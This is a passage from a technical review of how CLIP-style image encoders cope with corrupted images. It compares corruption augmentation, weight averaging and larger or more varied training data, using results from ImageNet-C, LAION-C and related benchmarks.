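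$$\epsilon\sum_{k}|g_k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\sum_{k} g_k^2}$$

A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 values. If the gap is equally sensitive to all of them, the attack shifts it $\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}/\sigma$ times as much as the noise typically does. For an attack of 4/255, this is about 76 times the typical shift from ImageNet-C's mildest noise and 16 times that from its heaviest, even though the noise changes the pixels far more. The attack has a larger effect because it changes every pixel value in the most harmful direction, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

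In this approximation, an encoder that resists attacks has low sensitivity $g$, so noise should affect it less too. But the approximation only holds for small changes to the image, and corruptions make much larger ones. Resisting every change within the attack's limit of 4/255 therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to corruptions. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C changes 84% of pixel values by more than that limit, and the mildest fog can raise a black pixel's brightness to 0.3, which is 19 times the limit.

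Heavy corruption can also destroy detail that an attack of 4/255 leaves visible. One kind of robustness may not transfer to another. In an experiment by Ford and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions.

Corruption augmentation may reduce accuracy on clean images less than TeCoA or FARE does, because it can leave most training images unchanged, while adversarial training uses the most misleading perturbation it can find for each image. *Double Visual Defense* tests only resistance to attacks, so it doesn't show whether Delta-CLIP is also robust to noise, blur or weather.

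### Averaging the original and retrained models

If a later training stage lowers clean accuracy, a developer may be able to recover some of it by averaging the weights of the two models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this method WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the merged model uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

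Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model runs as fast as a single model.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on labelled ImageNet images. The second column averages accuracy over five test sets with natural distribution shifts, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints:

| Model | ImageNet | Natural distribution shifts |
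|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Merged, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted sets. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models produced a model that was more accurate than either on both measures. Choosing one of the two models at random for each image would give about 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, and the averaged model scored more than 5 points higher on each.

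Averaging two separately trained networks usually gives a model no better than an untrained one. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and apparently stays in a region where accuracy remains high all the way between the two models' weights. For the same reason, a corruption-trained model could be merged with CLIP if it were fine-tuned from CLIP, but not if it were trained from scratch.

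When only the final classifier changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that, in this case, the original model was more confident on the shifted sets and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so each tended to have more influence where it was more accurate. With corruption training, the original model might similarly have more influence on clean images and the corruption-trained one on corrupted images, but only if the original is less confident when it misreads a noisy image.

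As an invented example, suppose CLIP scores 68% on clean images and 25% on corrupted ones, and that corruption training changes these scores to 62% and 45%. Choosing between the two models at random would average 65% on clean images and 35% on corrupted ones. A merged model with those same scores would only have gained accuracy on corrupted images by losing it on clean ones. To be worth using, a merged model would have to score close to 68% on clean images while keeping most of the 45% on corrupted ones.

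Merging also addresses the problem that fine-tuning can lower accuracy on other datasets while barely changing ImageNet accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 at two learning rates (training step sizes), the resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 on the shifted sets. Penalising distance from the original weights during fine-tuning didn't match the best results from merging. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the target images. A developer with clean and corrupted validation images could try other values without retraining.

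The paper's main experiments deliberately test natural shifts instead of synthetic corruption. The paper also reports similar trends when fine-tuning with stronger augmentation, but in the ImageNet experiments the original model was the more robust of the two models being averaged. With corruption training, the robustness to noise and blur would have to come from the fine-tuned model, and the ImageNet results don't show how much of it would remain after averaging.

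## How the gains compare with those from larger and more varied data

The main alternative to corruption augmentation is to train on more images. Web photographs vary in lighting, focus and compression, so a large collection may give some of the same protection as artificial noise and blur. But more data also raises accuracy on uncorrupted images, so a comparison has to separate gains in robustness from gains in overall accuracy.

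### Effective robustness

Better classifiers usually make fewer errors on every kind of image, damaged or not. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its clean accuracy would predict. They called the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

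The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 ImageNet classifiers trained without any special robustness method. They used a straight line on a log-odds scale, with slope $m$ and offset $k$:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} = m\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + k$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a later test set that closely follows ImageNet's original collection method, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. A classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would score about 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

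A method can have positive effective robustness and still reduce accuracy on shifted images, because lowering clean accuracy also lowers the accuracy expected on those images. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted images. A useful method needs a positive score on both measures. On one test made from video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but relative robustness was −8.5 points for ResNet-50s, which means they were less accurate on those frames than the ordinary network.

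### Why CLIP does well on natural shifts

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in at least five ways that could explain its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and this text with the CLIP loss, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most natural distribution shifts, the two models had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

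They then kept the web images and removed most of the language. They took an encoder that SimCLR had trained on the images of YFCC15M alone, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The table compares it with a CLIP model trained on all the captions:

| Training on YFCC15M, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average under natural shifts |
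|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under the shifts, and their effective robustness is similar.

The contrastive loss and the prompts made little difference either. Image-only contrastive models trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. Of more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names, some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing random guesses into the predictions would.

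Fang and colleagues relied on earlier results to rule out the number of images. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. That left the training distribution, meaning the kind of images in the dataset, as the main cause.

The evidence against captions and loss as causes of the robustness gains is strong, because the compared models used the same images. The evidence against dataset size is weaker, because the effect of shrinking a set of 1.2 million images is a poor guide to the effect of growing one to 400 million. Taori and colleagues suggest that size might only start to help beyond some point. In their tests, though, size alone was not enough. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000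 ImageNet classes reached +2.1.

In the YFCC15M experiment, SimCLR and CLIP were about equally robust to natural shifts, even though SimCLR augments images far more heavily. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of augmentation, but there is no sign of a large effect.

#### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on six data sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock did best on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's images of household objects.

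Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between that of the two models trained on 15 million pairs from just one source. Changing the proportions shifted effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same effective robustness as the mixture of 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same result as mixing the data.

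Nguyen and colleagues conclude that adding a data source can dilute the robustness that the best single source provides. A developer who hopes to gain robustness from more varied data therefore has to consider which images to add and which kind of distribution shift they should help with.

Both groups tested only natural shifts, not noise, blur or compression, so their conclusions about training data don't necessarily apply to ImageNet-C.

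### What more data does for ImageNet-C

The most useful scores come from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Before fine-tuning anything, they measured the zero-shot accuracy of publicly available CLIP models:

| Encoder | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
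| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 100 million pairs | 52.5% | 27.3% | 25.2 |
| | LAION, 400 million | 60.2% | 35.1% | 25.1 |
| | LAION, 2 billion | 66.6% | 41.6% | 25.0 |
| | OpenAI, 400 million | 59.6% | 35.9% | 23.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 40.2% | 26.9 |
| | LAION, 2 billion | 70.2% | 43.0% | 27.2 |
| | OpenAI, 400 million | 64.4% | 38.2% | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M, 12 million | 35.9% | 10.1% | 25.8 |
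| | YFCC15M, 15 million | 32.3% | 10.0% | 22.3 |
| | OpenAI, 400 million | 57.9% | 25.6% | 32.3 |

(OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores several points lower here than in the measurements by Wang and colleagues, so these rows are best compared only with each other.)

Training the ViT-B/32 on 20 times as much LAION data raised its accuracy by 14.3 points on corrupted images and 14.1 points on clean ones. The loss from corruption stayed at 25 points throughout. More data made the model better at recognising objects in general.

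Effective robustness leads to a similar conclusion. A log-odds line through the smallest and largest LAION models predicts 34.5% on ImageNet-C for the middle one, which scored 35.1%. The same line predicts 33.9% for OpenAI's model, 2 points below its actual score. Changing the source may therefore have mattered slightly more than changing the amount, though a line through two models is a crude baseline. The models with larger datasets were probably also trained for longer, so these scores don't separate the effect of data from that of compute.

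The ResNet-50 results show why accuracy on natural shifts doesn't predict accuracy on corrupted images. The model trained on CC12M scored 23.5% on sketches and the one trained on YFCC15M scored 7.3%, but their ImageNet-C scores differed by only 0.1 points. Training data with many drawings evidently improves accuracy on sketches but has little effect on accuracy under noise or blur.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models on a wider range of tests. On visual factors such as pose and background, models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same trend, but models trained on data from another source followed a different one. They also tested corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account, such as the blur from a camera focused too close. The type of image encoder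 affected results on these corruptions, and filtering the training data for quality improved them.

### Large datasets against augmentation in labelled classifiers

Nobody seems to have compared corruption augmentation with larger datasets in CLIP itself, but researchers did so for labelled classifiers in 2020. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, took a ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, and improved it in two ways. One version first trained on about a billion Instagram images labelled by hashtag, roughly 1,000 times as many as ImageNet contains. The other used only ImageNet but combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through damaged networks. In every column, lower is better:

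| Training | Clean error | mCE | Error on renditions (ImageNet-R) | Error on difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7% | 66.7 | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| With a billion Instagram images | 17.8% | 51.7 | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5 | 47.9% | 88.5% |

On ImageNet-C, augmentation did better than training on 1,000 times more data, but it did worse on every other benchmark. It hardly helped on difficult but uncorrupted photographs. Part of the Instagram-trained model's lead on renditions may come from similar images in its training data, since people post a lot of artwork on Instagram.

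Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment uses the 15 test corruptions directly, but the lead on ImageNet-C may still depend on similarity between training and test images. In Mintun and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods kept only 55% of its gain on dissimilar corruptions. If the same share applied here, the augmented network's gain of 22.2 mCE points would shrink to about 12, less than the 15 from Instagram data. The Instagram gain could shrink too, but Mintun and colleagues saw no consistent decline in networks whose robustness came from sources other than augmentation.

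A small test on real blur gave a similar result. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and tested several ResNet-50s on them. Augmentation with both methods reduced the error on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but the error on the real blurry photographs by only 7 points, from 58.7% to 51.7%. Training on ten times more labelled data reduced the error by 6 points on the artificial blurs and 3.9 points on the real ones. Augmentation therefore helped more than the extra data by 14 points on artificial blur, but by only 3 points on real blur.

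These results were part of a disagreement over whether robustness to synthetic corruption carries over to real images. Taori and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, and little benefit from any method except more diverse data. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that augmentation does help with renditions and real blur. They can both be right, because real blur resembles the artificial kind, while ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, where training on blur has no obvious reason to help.

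A more recent comparison includes CLIP encoders. Hwang and colleagues tested several ViT-B/16 models after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled photographs:

| First stage of training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million labelled images | 81.8% | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 84.5% | 66.5% | 43.2% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 85.5% | 63.0% | 55.4% |

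AugReg combines stronger augmentation with regularisation, which discourages the network from memorising its training images. Training with AugReg on 14 million images gave better accuracy on corrupted images than training on two billion LAION pairs, but accuracy on sketches was 12 points lower. AugReg raised accuracy by 8.2 points on ImageNet-C and by 2.7 points on clean images, so the gain on corrupted images can't come from better clean accuracy alone. However, AugReg includes changes of brightness and contrast, which are among the 15 test corruptions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of augmentation from that of regularisation.

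### Fine-tuning can undo the benefit of a large dataset

Many users fine-tune CLIP on their own small dataset, which may remove the robustness it gained from web data. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons or corrupted images, and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for all eight and averaged the change in accuracy.

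The models pretrained on the most data lost the most accuracy. Among zero-shot ViT-B/32 models, accuracy on the other datasets fell by 7.3 points for the model pretrained on 100 million LAION pairs, 23.8 points for the one pretrained on 400 million and 33.0 points for the one pretrained on two billion. Among ViT-B/16 models, the one pretrained on two billion pairs started out more accurate than the one pretrained on 400 million (53.5% against 50.2%) but ended up less accurate (16.1% against 19.0%).

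Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the clean ImageNet validation images, the same photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted to make ImageNet-C. This should have made ImageNet-C easier. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg did improve on it, from 66.5% to 69.7%, but the LAION model fell from 63.0% to 41.8%.

Much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning settings. Switching to AdamW and using a learning rate 100 times lower cut the average loss for a LAION ViT-B/16 from 38.1 points to 4.8. LAION and OpenAI models were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16s afterwards. Under the harsher settings, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights reduced the loss to 21.6 points.

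Adding corruption augmentation in a short later training stage on a small dataset could reduce robustness overall, unless the learning rate is low. It is also unknown whether robustness from corruption augmentation would persist through fine-tuning better than robustness from web data. Results from the AugReg models suggest that it might, but these models also differ from CLIP in their labels and loss.

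### LAION-C, a test with damage that the web lacks

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests how a web-trained model handles unfamiliar damage, because web images already contain noise and blur, and they offer a replacement. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage.

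They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur online:

- Mosaic: other pictures with matching average colours replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: strips of the image shift sideways and its colour channels separate.
- Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the original pixels.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of circles, squares and stars cover the image.
- Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the image.
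- Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become alternately lighter and darker.

Each comes at five intensities. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs of each. With so few classes, people could take the test too, and 19 did in a laboratory.

To check that these images really are less familiar, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between each test set and LAION. It compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features that an encoder, here a CLIP ViT-B, extracts from two sets of images:

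$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web images, but it doesn't show that ImageNet-C is close to them. Some of the 40 must come from subject matter, since ImageNet and LAION contain pictures of different things. Measuring the distance for uncorrupted ImageNet photographs would show how much the corruption adds.

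The models also scored lower on LAION-C, and their scores varied more. A ViT-H pretrained on two billion LAION pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 57.3%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. The best model averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best person scored 55.2%.

Zero-shot classification on ImageNet-C is far from solved. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gets about one image in four right at the highest severity. The claim that models have nearly solved the benchmark is based on tests by Li and colleagues, who mostly used encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet and in some tests used only 16 classes.

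#### Training on the exact distortions

Low scores on LAION-C could simply mean that the distortions destroy the object. To find out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions:

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
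| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undamaged, 16 classes | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%. The gains for geometric shapes and stickers are uncertain because a breakdown by intensity in the same paper doesn't match these averages. Accuracy at the strongest mosaic setting rose from 14.7% to 47.7%, so even those images retain usable information.

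This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an encoder trained on web images can learn from artificially distorted ones. The encoder still had large weaknesses after training on two billion image-text pairs, and training on a set about 6,000 times smaller removed most of them. But the test used the same distortions as the training, which is the most favourable case. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only to measure how much information the distorted images retain, and they warn against training on LAION-C for any other purpose.

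The clean scores are weak evidence that fine-tuning did little harm, because telling dogs from boats is so easy that the model was almost perfect to begin with. Its error rate still rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, and accuracy on finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, could have fallen much more. The fine-tuned model may also have lost accuracy on other datasets, as ImageNet-tuned models did in the adversarial experiments.

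### Do web images act as corruption augmentation?

Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores on older robustness tests reflect exposure to similar images in training. In that case, web data would work as a form of corruption augmentation that nobody planned. It would differ from the deliberate kind in three ways:

- The encoder never sees a damaged photograph next to its clean original.
- The damage depends on the subject. Night scenes are often noisy, for example, and sports photographs often have motion blur.
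- The caption may name the damage, as in "blurry photo of a dog", which rewards the encoder for representing blur instead of ignoring it.

A natural prediction is that large web datasets should help most with the damage that is common online. The Instagram network allows a rough check. These are corruption errors for eight of the 15 types, for the same three networks as before:

| Corruption | ImageNet only | With Instagram images | Reduction | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
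|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 66 | 41 | 25 | 39 |
| Pixelation | 61 | 40 | 21 | 34 |
| Impulse noise | 71 | 51 | 20 | 34 |
| Gaussian noise | 68 | 49 | 19 | 36 |
| Fog | 60 | 42 | 18 | 47 |
| JPEG | 64 | 51 | 13 | 50 |
| Elastic stretching | 74 | 67 | 7 | 59 |
| Frosted glass | 79 | 72 | 7 | 55 |

The gains from extra data partly match how common each corruption is in people's photographs. The data helped a lot with low contrast, low resolution and fog, which are common, and beat augmentation on fog. It helped little with elastic stretching and frosted glass, which hardly ever occur. But performance improved more on impulse noise, which is rare in modern photographs, than on JPEG compression, which is very common. Ordinary sensor noise may have prepared the network for impulse noise, and ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, so the network had less left to learn about compression. Because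 such explanations are so flexible, this comparison can't settle whether the extra data helped because it contained similar corruptions.

CLIP's scores suggest that training on large, varied web data gives at most weak robustness to corruption. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was trained on 400 million web images, but it classifies only 11% of images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise. It also loses about as many points under corruption as a supervised network of the same type. Perhaps web images contain plenty of mild damage but very little as severe as the heaviest noise.

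The constant 25-point loss across LAION datasets is harder to interpret. A larger random sample of LAION contains more damaged images, but their share stays about the same. If the share matters rather than the number, the loss should stay constant whether or not exposure to damaged images helps.

Researchers could test directly whether exposure to damaged web images explains the robustness gains from larger datasets. They could replace the blurry, noisy and heavily compressed images in a web dataset with sharp ones of the same subjects, then train again. If the ImageNet-C score hardly changed, exposure could not be the explanation. Equal gains on ImageNet-C and LAION-C from larger datasets would also count against it, because LAION-C uses distortions that are rare on the web, such as mosaics and pasted stickers.

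### What an equal comparison would require

Published comparisons of data and augmentation usually favour one side unintentionally. The Instagram network processed far more images than the augmented model it was compared with, which favoured data. Comparisons can also favour augmentation, because a model trained with extra views uses more compute for every image-caption pair, and a model without them could have used that compute to process more pairs.

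Differences in augmentation can also distort comparisons that seem to be about data. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million labelled images. On a 100-class test, it was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They used SimCLR's augmentation, which is much heavier than OpenAI's, and made 256 passes over the data, or about 600 million images counting repeats. The result shows that good labels can replace much web data, but the heavier augmentation may explain part of it. The result also covers only natural shifts.

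A fair test of corruption augmentation would hold four things constant or report them:

- The number of images the encoder processes, counting each altered copy as an image.
- Total compute, including the text encoder and any teacher.
- Accuracy on corruptions that differ from those used in training, such as LAION-C or the ten dissimilar ones from Mintun and colleagues.
- Clean accuracy, on ImageNet and on other datasets.

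#### A worked budget

Suppose that one pass through the image encoder costs 1 unit and one through the text encoder 0.2. (These costs are invented, but text encoders are often much cheaper.) An ordinary image-caption pair then costs 1.2 units, and a budget of 1.2 billion units pays for a billion pairs. If a share $f$ of the images also has a degraded copy, the number of pairs falls to

$$N = \frac{1.2\ \text{billion}}{1.2 + f}$$

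The LAION scores give a rough estimate of how many points the missing pairs would add. Going from 100 million to two billion pairs (4.3 doublings) added about 14 points on both clean and corrupted images, or 3.3 points per doubling.

| Use of the budget | Pairs | Estimated loss from having fewer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 1,000 million | – |
| Corrupted images replace 5% of clean ones | 1,000 million | None |
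| Degraded copies of 5% of images | 960 million | 0.2 points |
| Degraded copies of all images | 545 million | 2.9 points |
| Two extra views of all images | 375 million | 4.7 points |

The loss applies to both clean and corrupted accuracy, before counting any benefit from the corruption. If every image had a degraded copy, corruption training would have to add at least 2.9 points on ImageNet-C to match a plain model trained on more pairs. Half of AugReg's 8.2-point gain would be enough, but clean accuracy would still be about 3 points lower unless the extra views also improved it. If only 5% of images had degraded copies, the loss would be so small that almost any real gain would justify them.

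The estimate probably overstates the disadvantage of extra views. It is based on encoder passes, but SLIP's two extra views lengthened training by only 37%, which on the same scale corresponds to a loss of 1.5 points instead of 4.7. It also assumes an unlimited supply of new pairs. A developer who has run out of data can only repeat old images, and altered copies then help more. By this calculation, a developer with billions of unused pairs gains more from adding data, at least in clean accuracy.

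#### The closest published comparisons

No published experiment found so far meets all four conditions for CLIP. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* compared SLIP with ordinary CLIP at equal compute, but only on clean images. SLIP's augmentations also do not include noise or compression.

RangeAugment is closer to corruption augmentation in the type of damage it applies, since it includes noise. But its ViT-H comparison changed both the amount of data and the augmentation, and the scores are for clean images. Perception Encoder's 0.7-point gain from augmentation is also an average over clean images.

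For corrupted images, the ResNeXt-101 experiment is still the best guide, because Hendrycks and colleagues reported clean accuracy and kept the test corruptions out of training. Augmentation did better than 1,000 times more data on ImageNet-C, but not on undamaged images. Repeating the experiment with CLIP would take only two or three models. For instance, one ViT-B/32 could be trained on 400 million LAION pairs with 5% of the images corrupted, and another on the same pairs without corruption. A third, also without corruption, could use any compute saved by skipping it to train on more pairs. Each model would have to be trained more than once, because results can differ by half a point through chance alone.
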